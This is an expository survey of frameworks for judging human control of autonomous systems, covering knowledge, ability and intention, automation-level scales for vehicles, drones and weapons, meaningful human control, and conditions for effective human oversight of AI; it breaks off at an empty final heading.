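# Knowledge, ability and intention in frameworks for human control of autonomous systems

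## What it means to control an autonomous system

An autonomous system is a machine that carries out a task for some time without step-by-step human commands. Examples include delivery robots, cars that steer themselves on motorways and anti-missile guns on warships. Most such systems still have an operator, a person who uses the system, supervises it or can intervene while it runs. The operator's degree of control matters for safety, because someone may have to stop the machine, and for law and morals, because someone may have to answer for what it did.

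Engineers, philosophers, lawyers and arms-control campaigners have all built frameworks for judging whether a person controls an autonomous system. Many of these frameworks consider what the operator knows, can do and intends. These three parts are not an agreed standard, however. Frameworks name them differently, and some add a fourth or leave one out.

### Intention, ability and knowledge

In 1984, the philosopher Daniel Dennett defined control by saying that A controls B if and only if A can bring B into any state A wants, as long as B can normally be in that state. The last clause means that a driver can control a car even though the car cannot fly. *What does “Meaningful Human Control” mean?*, a training card written in collaboration with the British defence laboratory Dstl, splits the definition into two parts. The controller has intentions about how the thing should behave and the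 ability to make it behave that way.

Knowledge does not appear in Dennett's wording. The military ethicist Deane Baker added it in the 2022 book *Should We Ban Killer Robots?*, arguing that a person who controls something must also know how to do so. For example, if a device has an unlabelled on/off switch, a user who doesn't know the switch is there does not control the device, while a user who does know may control it completely. Dennett's "can" could be read as already including knowledge, but it is safer to list knowledge separately because "can" is ambiguous. The first user cannot stop the device at will, yet is physically able to press the switch.

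A simple case illustrates the three parts. A delivery robot travels along the pavement at walking pace while a supervisor in an office watches its camera picture. The supervisor can tell the robot to pause or choose another route for it. Roadworks have closed the pavement ahead. The supervisor wants the robot to wait and presses pause, and the robot waits.

If the radio link drops, the supervisor loses the ability to make the robot wait, because the command never arrives. The supervisor still wants the robot to wait and still knows which command to send.

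If the link is restored but a software update has replaced the pause button with an icon that the supervisor does not recognise, the supervisor cannot stop the robot, for lack of knowledge. The robot would still obey a pause command, and a colleague who has read the update notes could stop it. If the camera picture froze instead, the supervisor would know how to pause the robot but not that there was a reason to. Baker's condition, strictly taken, concerns only know-how, while other frameworks also include knowledge of the situation and of the machine's limits.

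Intention is harder to interpret than the other conditions. Suppose the link works, the icon is familiar and the roadworks are in plain view, but the supervisor does not care what the robot does, and it drives into the barrier. Dennett's wording concerns what A *can* do, so on a literal reading this supervisor has control but is not using it. On the training card's reading, a controller must actually have intentions about the machine, so the indifferent supervisor does not qualify. The difference matters in practice because an inspector who checked only the equipment and the training records would find nothing wrong. A supervisor who wants to push the robot through a crowd of pedestrians to meet a delivery target has control on either reading. To rule that case out, a framework needs a further condition on which intentions are appropriate to the job.

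Controlling an outcome takes more than causing it. Dennett (2019) illustrates the difference in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* with the examples of remote control and ballistic trajectories. A gunner causes a shell to land in a particular place but cannot correct its path after firing, whereas the pilot of a radio-controlled aircraft can correct its path until it lands. A person can remain responsible for an outcome after losing control of it. According to the training card, someone who throws a stone at a window and runs away before it hits is still responsible for the broken glass because the result was easy to predict.

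### Layers, degrees and levels of automation

The phrase "level of control" has two meanings that are easily confused. In one, a level is a layer of the task. The psychologist John Michon divided driving into three layers in 1985, and *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2020) uses them to work out who controls an automated car. Strategic control covers the general plan of a trip, such as the route. Tactical control covers manoeuvres, such as overtaking. Operational control covers the vehicle's movement from moment to moment. For the delivery robot, the address and route are strategic, the choice between waiting behind a pram and going round it is tactical, and the speed of each wheel is operational. A supervisor who can only set the robot's route has only strategic control.

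In the other meaning, a level is the degree to which a person can get the system to do what they intend. The training card's example of a low degree is an unmarked dial that turns a machine left or right but does not let the user set how far. The card's term for this is "bare control", and it would probably not count as meaningful. Meaningful control does not have to be absolute, however. Any operator might suddenly fall ill, but that possibility does not remove control as long as such events are neither routine nor expected.

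The degree of control can vary independently at each layer. The robot's supervisor may have complete control over the destination but only bare control over the speed, so saying that an operator has "a high level of control" means little unless the speaker specifies the layer.

A third kind of scale, levels of automation, grades the machine rather than the person. The best known is the 0-to-5 scale for road vehicles in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers usually call J3016.

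| Level | Name | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | At most warns or intervenes for a moment | Drives |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers, or regulates speed | Does the rest of the driving and supervises |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers and regulates speed | Watches the road, supervises and deals with hazards |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Does all the driving, within set conditions | Stays ready to take over on request |
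| 4 | High driving automation | Does all the driving and handles its own failures, within set conditions | Need not do anything |
| 5 | Full driving automation | As level 4, without the set conditions | Need not do anything |

Engineers call the set conditions, such as a type of road or a defined area of a city, the operational design domain. Handling a failure means bringing the car to a stable stop. The biggest change is between levels 3 and 4. At level 3, the system can request help from a person but must then keep driving for at least several seconds. At level 4, it must handle the situation even if nobody responds.

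Michon's layers also appear in the scale. According to the joint edition of the taxonomy from ISO and SAE International (2021), which is technically equivalent to J3016, the driving task includes only operational and tactical functions. Levels 1 and 2 automate steering, speed control or both, and a limited part of watching for hazards. Levels 3 to 5 automate all operational and tactical functions. Strategic decisions about whether, when and where to travel are outside the driving task at every level. A passenger who picks the destination of a level 5 car therefore has strategic control but may have no operational or tactical control.

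Each level of the scale describes the role that designers expect each party to play, not what anyone actually does. A driver who ignores the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. The level also applies to the feature in use at the time, so the same car may run at level 2 on the motorway and at level 0 in a side street. The standard does not support reading the scale as a measure of human control, from full control at level 0 to none at level 5, and it lists "control" as a deprecated term. A level alone does not show whether the person behind the wheel knows what is going on, can react in time or intends to.

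Calvert and colleagues add the missing human side in a short table. At levels 1 to 3, the automation has operational control, with some help from the driver, and the driver monitors. At levels 4 and 5, the automation has operational control and does the monitoring. Their entry for level 3 departs from the standard, in which the system watches the road and the person only has to be ready to take over. The table's last column shows who might have *meaningful* human control. At levels 4 and 5, that is the system's designer, who may be far from the car.

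### Meaningful human control and the responsibility gap

That phrase comes from an argument about weapons. In 2011 the British Ministry of Defence published a doctrine note on unmanned aircraft. It described a drone that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, and said that letting the drone fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step". The note added that this could be entirely legal if the system properly assessed the principles of the law of war. Ministers meanwhile assured Parliament that weapons would always be under human control.

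Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper from a British campaign group, set the two statements side by side. It pointed out that the ministers' promise was too easy to keep. Even a fully autonomous weapon has some human who sets parameters for its mission, so on a loose reading every weapon is under human control. The paper called instead for *meaningful* human control over individual attacks, with three requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the reasons for picking out a given object, the aims of the mission and the effects of the weapon. A human must start the attack by a positive action. And the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. The first two requirements are recognisably knowledge and ability. The third is accountability rather than Dennett's intention, and accountability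 is more a reason for wanting control than a part of it.

Wood (2026) credits Richard Moyes of Article 36 with coining "meaningful human control" and complains that the group gave only a passing idea of what the term required. The vagueness was partly deliberate, since Roff and Moyes (2016) use "meaningful" mainly to signal that people still need to work out a definition together. As the phrase spread, UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, noticed speakers dropping the words "over individual attacks", so that one person might mean control over a weapon system, another control over its critical functions, and a third control over each strike. Researchers have since applied the idea to medicine and driverless vehicles. The current wording in the UN talks on autonomous weapons is "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which Wood regards as a new label for the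 same concern.

Part of that concern is the responsibility gap, in which a serious wrong occurs and there may be no person who can fairly answer for it. Suppose an autonomous weapon selects its own target and kills a civilian. The commander did not choose that target, the programmer could not have foreseen the situation, and punishing the machine would make no sense.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that a government cannot close the responsibility gap by naming somebody in advance to take the blame. Some kinds of legal liability require only a fairly simple causal link between a person and a harm, but criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Convicting an operator who lacked these would be unfair, and courts might find it hard to do at all. These four conditions are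 close to the three-part pattern of knowledge, ability and intention, with ability divided into capacity and opportunity.

Keeping a person "in the loop" does not guarantee control either. The person may only press a button by reflex when a light comes on, or may influence some parts of the process but not the ones that matter morally. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore draw on a theory of moral responsibility from the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold people responsible for actions that come from a decision process that is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of that process and derive two conditions for control. Tracking requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts around it. Tracing requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use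 to understand its capabilities and their own moral responsibility for what it does. Neither condition requires a person to operate the system directly, so a designer can also have control over it.

Some legal scholars and ethicists insist that a human must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Wood disagrees, and argues that a human can control even an "off-the-loop" system, which nobody can guide or override after launch. (A human takes a direct part in the decisions of an "in-the-loop" system, and can override an "on-the-loop" system throughout.) Wood argues that by limiting in advance where an off-the-loop weapon operates and what it may engage, the person who deploys it makes it an extension of that person's will. Like Dennett's gunner, the deployer has a good deal of control up to the moment of firing and none afterwards. That may be enough to make the deployer responsible,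 as it is for the stone-thrower, but it doesn't let anyone correct a mistake. How much that matters depends on how well the deployer could predict what the system would meet.

### Control as setting and achieving goals

All of these accounts describe control *over* something. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) propose dropping the "over". They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a desired state of the world. Under this definition, humanity does not control the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does, and a lottery winner was not in control, because nobody can win the lottery reliably without cheating.

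Dennett's definition takes A's wants as given and defines control by whether B obeys. The 2026 proposal counts forming goals, and revising them when they fail, as part of control. It leaves out B, so control depends on whether A gets the result. In the paper's example, a farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook stays hungry. Similarly, the delivery robot's supervisor might command every wheel and still not control deliveries, because the warehouse keeps loading the wrong parcels. But a shop owner with no access to the robot might control deliveries, because they can call a reliable courier when the robot gets stuck.

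Chin and colleagues list four requirements for control: the setting and resetting of goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; enough capacity in the system pursuing the goals to cope with its environment; and a fit between the goals of the parts and those of the whole. A heater that is too weak for a blizzard fails the third requirement, so it does not control the room's temperature, however good its thermostat. The requirements cover knowledge, ability and intention, but these are spread across a whole organisation and its equipment instead of belonging to one operator. Like Michon, Chin and colleagues separate strategic, tactical and operational layers, though they take the terms from management theory. They stress that losing control at a low layer need not mean losing it at a higher one.

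The wider definition suits companies, governments and other groups, for which "who is pressing the button?" is often the wrong question. It is harder to apply to one person at one console. It leaves "plausible" and "reliable" to be settled case by case, and an operator can fail its test even when there is no fault in the machine, the training or the operator. Dennett's narrower relation, with Baker's knowledge requirement added, gives an assessor more definite things to check when judging whether a particular person controls a particular system.

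## Scales that grade the human's part in control

The delivery robot's supervisor might steer it by hand all day, or might type in an address in the morning and do nothing else. Engineers have used numbered scales to grade such differences since the 1970s. Most of these scales run from a person doing everything to a machine doing everything, but they measure different things. Some grade who makes a decision, and others grade how detailed the operator's commands are, how far ahead the operator is thinking, or who can step in.

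### Who makes the decision

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank were studying a remotely operated robot for underwater welding. They broke its work into small steps and noticed that some needed a reaction faster than a picture could reach the operator and a command could return. No operator, however skilled, could do those steps, so the robot had to. The human could still do the slower ones. Sheridan and Verplank drew up ten levels of automation to describe who does what in any single step. *Human Performance Modeling* (Andrews, 2020), a thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, gives a version that runs roughly as follows.

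| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the human plans, decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the human approves |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to object, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human on request |
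| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the human |

The most important boundary for an operator is between levels 5 and 6. If the operator has fallen asleep, nothing happens at level 5, but the action goes ahead at level 6. From level 7 up, the operator has no say beforehand, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the operator finds out afterwards. The scale therefore uses a single number for both ability and knowledge, with ability changing in the lower part and knowledge in the upper part.

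In 2000, Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens started from a simple model of human thinking in which a person senses something, interprets it with the help of memory, chooses a response and carries it out. They matched each stage with a job a machine could do: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. A designer can then set a separate level of automation for each stage. For example, the delivery robot could find the roadworks in its camera picture and point them out by itself, leave the supervisor to choose between waiting and a detour, and then drive the chosen route unaided.

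Two machines with the same rating on a single scale can have different ratings on the four-stage model. Suppose two robots each leave the choice of route to a supervisor, but one shows the raw camera picture and the other shows only the obstacles that its software classifies as important. The second robot's supervisor still chooses the route but depends on the software for the facts. The model's drawback is that ten levels at each of four stages give 10,000 possible arrangements for one decision, and a machine that switches between even a few of them gives its operator a lot to keep track of.

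### How detailed the operator's commands are

Johnson (2017), in *A Framework for Analyzing and Discussing Level of Human Control Abstraction*, pointed out that a machine's level of autonomy does not necessarily determine its operator's workload, and proposed grading the operator's tasks instead of the machine's autonomy. The resulting Level of Human Control Abstraction (LHCA) scale has five levels, which are easiest to see with a small fixed-wing drone.

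1. In direct control, the operator's joysticks set the exact position of the rudder and the other control surfaces, and the power of the motor.
2. In augmented control, the joysticks set how the drone should move, for example how fast it should roll. Software works out the positions of the control surfaces and corrects for a crosswind.
3. In parametric control, the operator enters values such as a height and a speed, and an autopilot holds them. The operator still has to watch for obstacles.
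4. In goal-oriented control, the operator names a goal, such as landing at a certain place. The drone plans the path and avoids the obstacles.
5. In mission-capable control, the operator enters the mission before take-off and may never touch the controls again.

If an operator gives several kinds of command at once, the most detailed one sets the level. A driver who has switched on ordinary cruise control is still at level 1, because steering still takes the driver's full attention. The scale's developers applied it to a range of existing vehicles and found that all those with people on board ran at levels 1 to 3, and only drones went higher. One drone worked only at level 5, because its makers intended it for operators with little training flying close to obstacles, where a human would react too slowly.

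A higher level should mean less work for the operator. Andrews tested this with a computer simulation of a fighter pilot who directs three drones against four enemy aircraft while flying their own plane. Much of the data came from an earlier experiment in which nine former military pilots flew such a mission in a simulated cockpit. The model adds up each task's demands on the pilot's sight, hearing, thinking and other capacities, and treats a total of about 60 as overload.

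The average load was 33.83 when the simulated pilot had no drones to direct. It rose to 43.22 with parametric control, in which the pilot gave steering instructions such as "turn left 45 degrees". It was 42.73 with goal-oriented commands such as "intercept target 1", and 42.15 with broader ones such as "attack target 1". Directing drones therefore added about nine points, while the level of control made a difference of about one.

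Even that one point came partly from the assumptions. Andrews had set the time to give an order at 40 seconds for steering, 10 for the narrower goals and 5 for the broader ones, and had given steering slightly higher demand scores. The simulation's results follow from those figures, so they cannot confirm that real pilots would find the higher levels easier. In another version the load fell to 19.77, but the pilot no longer attacked anyone personally and gave the drones a mixture of all three kinds of command. That drop came from removing a task, so it is not evidence that higher levels reduce the load either.

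A higher level can be safer or more dangerous, depending on the aircraft, the automation and the operator. According to *Applying Control Abstraction to the Design of Human–Agent Teams*, which applies the scale to existing aircraft, flying a helicopter-like drone safely often takes more control inputs than a human can manage, so handing the fastest corrections to software reduces the risk. If the automation is unreliable and a trained, alert operator is available, leaving more of the control with the human is probably safer.

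### What happens over an episode

The older scales mostly assume one machine with one level, so they are a poor fit for a control room where several automated systems run side by side and change their behaviour during a shift. Lundberg and Johansson (2020) make this criticism in *A framework for describing interaction between human operators and autonomous … systems* and propose the Joint Control Framework, which describes an episode moment by moment. An analyst lists the processes going on and who or what is controlling them, identifies the levels, out of six, at which people and machines exchange information or commands, and then plots those exchanges over time.

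The six "levels of autonomy in cognitive control" rank information, decisions and actions by how abstract they are. Level 1 (physical) concerns particular objects, such as the position of one aircraft. Level 2 (implementations) concerns which resources do what and when. Level 3 (generic) covers standard plans and procedures, and level 4 (values) covers measures and trade-offs such as congestion. Level 5 (effects) concerns overall goals, and level 6 (frames) concerns the kind of situation, for example an ordinary landing or an emergency. Levels 1 and 2 deal with how something happens, levels 3 and 4 with what happens, and levels 5 and 6 with why.

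The plot, which Lundberg and Johansson call a Score, has six parallel lines like a musical stave, one for each level, with time running along them. The analyst marks points on the lines for the moments when the operator can receive information (perception points), decide (decision points) or affect the process (action points).

One example is a landing clearance in an air traffic control tower simulator. The controller checks the aircraft's position and call sign on the radar (a perception point on line 1) and recognises that the aircraft is ready to land (a decision point on line 6). The controller then reads the wind (line 1), decides whether it suits the plan for the landing (line 3) and passes the information to the pilot (line 1). Next, the controller looks along the runway (several perception points on line 1), decides that it is clear (line 2) and decides that the aircraft can land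 (line 6). Finally, the controller gives the go-ahead (line 3) and names the runway (line 1).

Every perception point in this episode is on the lowest line, while most of the decisions are higher up. No machine turns the positions of objects into a judgement about the landing, so the controller has to use skill to make that judgement.

The second example is a design for managing drone traffic over a city. The operator sees congestion on a coloured map, decides whether it is too high and sets a limit, all on line 4. The automation then refuses take-off to some drones. Because the points are close together, the job looks easy, as long as the operator trusts the automation. An operator who doubts its choices must go down to line 1 and check the flights one by one. If the designers removed the map, the operator would have to work upwards, estimating congestion from the positions of individual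 drones.

The Score is useful because it can show where an operator needs knowledge that the display does not supply. It is also laborious, and Lundberg and Johansson suggest that long episodes may need software tools. They had not measured how much effort the method takes or tried it through a complete design project.

### How far ahead the operator is thinking

The same operator at the same console can be in control one minute and overwhelmed the next. In 1993, Erik Hollnagel, a specialist in human reliability, described this variation using four modes of control.

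In strategic control, the operator looks well ahead and works towards higher-level goals. The delivery robot's supervisor might plan the afternoon's routes so that no robot passes a school at closing time. In tactical control, the operator follows known procedures and plans a few steps ahead. In opportunistic control, the operator reacts, perhaps out of habit, to whatever stands out most, such as the loudest alarm. In scrambled control, the operator chooses the next action almost at random, as in a panic.

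Some of these names also appear in Michon's layers of driving, but with different meanings. For example, choosing a route is a strategic task in Michon's sense, but a supervisor can do it in a scrambled way.

Hollnagel held that competence and available time largely determine the mode of control. Competence consists of the actions an operator can carry out in the situation and the plans, rules and procedures the operator can use to choose between them. Available time is the time the operator *feels* is left, which depends on the real time left and on how quickly the process is changing. A change in mode can reinforce itself. A panicking operator who makes a wrong move is further from the goal with less time left, and panics more. A correct move brings the goal closer, so the operator feels less rushed and can start to plan again.

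Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues tested the modes in an experiment, reported in *Testing Hollnagel’s Contextual Control Model*. They trained 24 teams of four people for an hour on a simulated gas network, then had them run it for about an hour. Each person managed one area, and the team had to balance supply and demand without letting the pressure go too high or too low. Some teams sat together and others worked in separate rooms, linked by telephone and video. Half of the teams had a realistic picture of valves and gas holders, and half had an abstract display in which a polygon changed shape as the network went out of balance.

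A researcher watched the recordings and assigned each minute to one of the modes. A second researcher coded three of the 24 tapes, and the two sets of codes agreed fairly well (correlation 0.793). Hollnagel's model predicts that people move through the modes in order, without skipping any. Only five of the 280 changes of mode skipped one. Two went from strategic to opportunistic control, and three went from tactical to scrambled. The teams also recovered often, moving from scrambled back to opportunistic control 45 times and from opportunistic back to tactical 77 times.

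This is good evidence for the order of the modes, though recording one mode per minute could hide a brief intermediate stage. It is weaker evidence for the causes, because the experiment varied the equipment and seating, not competence or time pressure. Teams in the same room spent more time in tactical control, and separated teams with the realistic display spent more time in scrambled control. Working arrangements may therefore affect how much control people have, even when their formal role stays the same.

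### Who can step in

Lawyers and regulators usually want to know whether a person must be present and what that person can override. In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) compared American policies on autonomous weapons and self-driving vehicles, using documents from 2012 to 2018. They sorted the kinds of human control they found into two groups.

Direct control happens while the system is running. The human may be in the loop, like an ordinary driver, or on the loop, able to override the system. Firlej and Taeihagh call this override a "finger on the button" for weapons and "hands on the wheel" for cars. Remote control can be either type, depending on whether the distant person is driving or only standing by.

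People exercise indirect control before a system operates. They can make the system reliable and predictable through design, testing and legal review, or give it an "ethical code", meaning rules for situations such as an unavoidable crash. With an ethical code, the system both operates and handles any intervention itself. Firlej and Taeihagh found that existing regulations had hardly developed this type of control.

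The two fields used these types differently. The Pentagon's 2012 directive called for weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". In its guidance, the transport department no longer assumed that a vehicle would have a human driver, and states that still required one mostly saw the driver as a temporary safety backup. The typology shows such policy differences well but has no degrees within each type, so an override that gives a person a minute to act and one that gives a second both count as a human on the loop.

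### One inspection, three grades

Suppose a company can choose between two drones to inspect a bridge for cracks. The operator flies the first by joystick while software keeps it steady. The software also decides which marks on the concrete are cracks, files the report and deletes the other pictures without telling anyone. The second drone flies itself to whichever girder the operator names, and the operator can stop it at any time. Its software suggests which marks are cracks but adds a mark to the report only if the operator approves.

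| Scale | First drone | Second drone |
|---|---|---|
| LHCA | Level 2, augmented control | Level 4, goal-oriented control |
| Sheridan and Verplank, for reporting a crack | Level 10 | Level 5 |
| Firlej and Taeihagh, for the flight | Remote, in the loop | Remote, on the loop |

The first operator has closer control on LHCA and on Firlej and Taeihagh's typology, but the second has closer control on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. All three grades are correct. They differ because LHCA concerns the movement of a vehicle, whereas Sheridan and Verplank's levels can apply to any decision, including what goes into a report. If the company applied Sheridan and Verplank's scale to the steering, the first operator would have closer control on that scale too. For the bridge's owner, who wants to know about cracks, the second drone leaves more of the important decision to a person.

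### Does a level show that anyone is in control?

The main objection to using levels as a measure of human control is that a level describes a system's design, while control depends on a particular operator at a particular time. A system that gives its operator ten seconds to object has the same level whether the operator is an expert watching one drone or a beginner watching twelve.

The F-16 fighter is an extreme case. If the plane is about to hit the ground and the pilot does not respond to warnings, an automatic system levels the wings and holds a safe height. LHCA puts the plane at level 3 during this manoeuvre, because the system is only holding set values and cannot avoid other aircraft. At level 3, avoiding obstacles is mainly the operator's job. But the pilot may well be unconscious, which is one of the emergencies the system exists for. LHCA's developers accepted that the pilot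 is still responsible for avoiding other aircraft, and treated a mid-air collision as a risk that designers and operators accept. This classification is consistent, but it does not mean that the pilot controls the plane.

Firlej and Taeihagh use an imaginary weapon to raise a similar problem. It picks its own target and gives a human very little time to veto the attack. The human is formally on the loop, but Firlej and Taeihagh leave open whether the weapon is under human control. They also found no specific guidance in the 2012 directive on how an operator should use the override.

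Defenders of levels can reply that the scales were not meant to certify operators. A designer needs some vocabulary of this kind before there is an operator to assess. Sheridan and Verplank wanted to decide which steps a welding robot had to do for itself, and signal delay mattered more to that decision than who was at the controls. Miller, in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, describes a set of levels as "simply a convenient parsing" of the many ways people and automation can work together.

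This reply is right about the original purpose, so the objection applies more to people who misuse levels than to the levels themselves. But even dividing up the work requires some assumptions about people. Whether a task should stay with the human depends partly on whether trained and alert humans will be available, as the LHCA work on risk acknowledges. A designer who gives an operator ten seconds to object has assumed that ten seconds is enough, and the level does not record whether anyone checked that assumption.

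Hollnagel's modes avoid the objection because they describe what an operator is actually doing. But an operator's mode can change within a minute, so a regulator cannot approve a machine for "tactical control" in advance.

Recent work on adaptive automation, in which people and machines shift tasks between them as conditions change, tries to improve level-based scales instead of abandoning them. In *Designing by Degree*, van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) criticise existing scales because they fix who has authority but give little guidance on how people form good decisions and adapt them over time. They start from a NASA scale with eight levels for each of four steps: observing, orienting, deciding and acting. They add diagrams, a name for each level and a note of whether the human is in, on or out of the loop. The names run from "human" and "operated" at the bottom to "goal delegation"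 at level 6 and "mission delegation" at level 8.

The team designed two control screens for a fleet of uncrewed naval boats. One used level 4, at which the automation proposes tasks and the human selects among them. The other used level 6, at which the human sets goals and can intervene only after the automation has begun to act. Two naval experts tried both screens in a scenario that became steadily more urgent, and neither level was clearly better throughout. The team then built a mixed version. Its automation gathers and interprets information largely by itself and ranks the possible actions, but the operator can look at the unfiltered data and overrule the ranking. Routine manoeuvres go ahead automatically, while dangerous or escalating ones need approval. Two more experts evaluated this version and also preferred different levels for different steps.

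Four experts' opinions of prototype screens are weak evidence, and nobody measured whether the mixed version led to better decisions. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had allowed for different levels at different stages a quarter of a century earlier. The added labels also don't settle who is in control. At level 4, the automation carries out its own proposal if the human has not chosen a task in time, yet van Tuijn and colleagues class the human as in the loop. Sheridan and Verplank would put that arrangement at level 6, where the automation acts unless the human objects.

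The more useful addition is a list of requirements for the mixed version's operator. The operator must be able to interpret raw sensor data when necessary, judge ranked options under time pressure, and know which parts of the job are automated. The operator also needs training in reading the software's explanations, to avoid relying on them too much. An assessor could test a particular person on each of these requirements, which isn't possible with a level number.

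## Four conditions for effective human oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose four conditions for any operator who supervises a high-risk AI system: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Assessors can start from these conditions instead of writing a new list for every machine. The team included computer scientists, philosophers, psychologists and lawyers. Their paper argues for a set of definitions and reports no experiment.

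Sterz and colleagues start from the view that oversight is mainly meant to reduce risk, then ask what a person needs to do that reliably. They acknowledge that someone who puts accuracy or public trust first might define effectiveness differently.

### How each condition can fail alone

Imagine a factory robot that hands parts to a worker while an operator stands by with a stop button. The robot's arm starts to swing towards the worker's head.

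Causal power is the power to establish a "sufficient causal connection" to whatever needs changing. An operator lacks it if someone has cut the wire to the stop button, because the arm keeps moving even if the operator sees the danger and presses at once. Causal power does not always require a stop button. For software that assesses university applications, it may be enough that the operator can disregard a recommendation and report the problem to the supplier. However, Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", which only seem to make a difference, such as a disconnected button or an objection that the organisation ignores by default. Halting a whole production line is a real option, even though it is unattractive.

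Suppose the button works, but a faulty display shows the robot in a slow mode in which the arm would stop by itself. The operator lacks epistemic access, or "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". This knowledge includes what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. Sometimes it also includes social or ethical knowledge, without which an operator might not recognise an unfair decision. The operator can be unsure about a lot, as long as they know enough to deal with the risk.

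An operator who freezes in panic has a working button, knows what it does and wants to press it, but lacks self-control, the ability to decide on any available action and carry it out. The paper's own examples include boredom, severe lack of sleep and seizures. These are less clear-cut because they often remove knowledge too. An operator whose mind has wandered, for example, may not see the arm at all. Sterz and colleagues accept this overlap and suggest that self-control is often a precondition for the other two. They count a split-second lunge for the button as self-controlled.

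The fourth condition is that the overseer has "intentions that are fitting for their role". An operator fails it if they see the arm coming and let it swing because a stoppage would spoil the shift's output figures. The role requires an intention to reduce risks while giving suitable weight to other interests, so an operator who stops the line every five minutes just in case might fail it too. Laziness, conflicting interests and malice can all break this condition. In one of the paper's examples, a racist who oversees a university admission system may have all the power, knowledge and self-control the job needs, but overrides high rankings for people of colour. The condition adds a test of appropriate intentions, which Dennett's definition lacks.

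Causal power and self-control are both parts of ability. Causal power depends mostly on the equipment and the organisation, and self-control mostly on the person, much like the opportunity and capacity that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven list for criminal responsibility. The distinction is useful because the two have different remedies. A company can restore causal power by repairing a button, and self-control by shortening a shift. Epistemic access is the knowledge component, and is broader than the know-how that Baker required. Fitting intentions are the intention component.

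Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence out of their conditions. Roughly speaking, a competent person knows what to do and is able to do it. The other conditions already cover most of that, so adding competence would count the same thing twice. Competence makes an operator more likely to meet the other conditions but does not guarantee it. For example, an expert radiologist has no causal power over a diagnosis if the hospital's software discards every correction. The drawback of leaving competence out is that an employer can test it before the job starts, whereas an operator's self-control or knowledge of the situation can change from hour to hour.

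### Effectiveness and moral responsibility

Sterz and colleagues equate effectiveness with moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. They adapt their first three conditions from a common philosophical account, on which a person is morally responsible for something if and only if they have the power to affect it, know enough about their situation, and can decide on an action and carry it out. The racist in the admissions office meets these three conditions but lacks fitting intentions, and is therefore fully responsible but not effective. Several people can be responsible for the same risk, such as an operator and the company that deploys the system. Sterz and colleagues caution against treating this account as a model for legal responsibility.

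The equation follows from the definitions, but the three conditions may not capture moral responsibility. One difficult case is an operator who turns up drunk and cannot react when the arm swings. The operator lacks self-control at that moment, so on a literal reading they are not responsible for failing to stop it, though most people would blame them. A defender can reasonably reply that the operator met all three conditions earlier, when deciding to drink before a shift. But the operator is then like the stone-thrower, responsible for harm they could no longer prevent, and the equation works only if both sides refer to the same moment.

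The equation also works only if both sides refer to the same thing. Suppose an operator doesn't bother to press the button, unaware that the wire is cut. The operator could not have prevented the injury and, by the equation, is not responsible for it. But they are responsible for not trying, because they could have tried.

A more serious challenge comes from AI agents, which carry out long series of actions on a person's behalf. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a research leader whose agent handles dozens of emails and meeting requests an hour. If the agent forwards an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person, the leader will have neither foreseen nor controlled that message. A theory that required such control over each action would leave a responsibility gap "by construction", because people delegate to agents to avoid checking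 each one.

Baum and colleagues instead propose "strict moral answerability". Under this view, the leader must answer for the harm regardless of fault, because they could have taken precautions earlier by setting suitable rules for the agent, inspecting its work and revising the rules.

Kevin Baum co-wrote both papers, and the two accounts are compatible if they describe different kinds of responsibility. The leader may also meet all four conditions for the agent's rules, though not for each email. But the equation cannot cover every sense in which a person may have to answer for a machine.

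Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested the narrower question of whether people *feel* responsible when their choices are restricted. Their 274 participants watched ten short videos from a delivery drone. In each video, the drone ran into a problem such as bad weather, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose an action. A simulated AI greyed out unsafe actions, leaving some participants with six to choose from and others with four, two or one. Everyone could also reject all the actions, but did so in under 2% of decisions. On the last flight, the drone crashed whatever they chose.

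Participants with one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. They also felt they had contributed less to the crash and known less, even though every group watched the same videos. Having two, four or six actions made no detectable difference to how responsible participants felt. This fits the idea that responsibility depends on causal power and knowledge, and suggests that even a small real choice may be enough to make people feel responsible. However, feeling responsible is different from being responsible, and the participants were not experts and faced no real consequences.

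The group with one action also made the fastest and most accurate decisions. The AI had removed every wrong answer, so the participants had little left to contribute. The flights were safest when the human had the least causal power, which means making an operator more effective, in the paper's sense, does not necessarily make the whole system safer.

### What helps and what hinders

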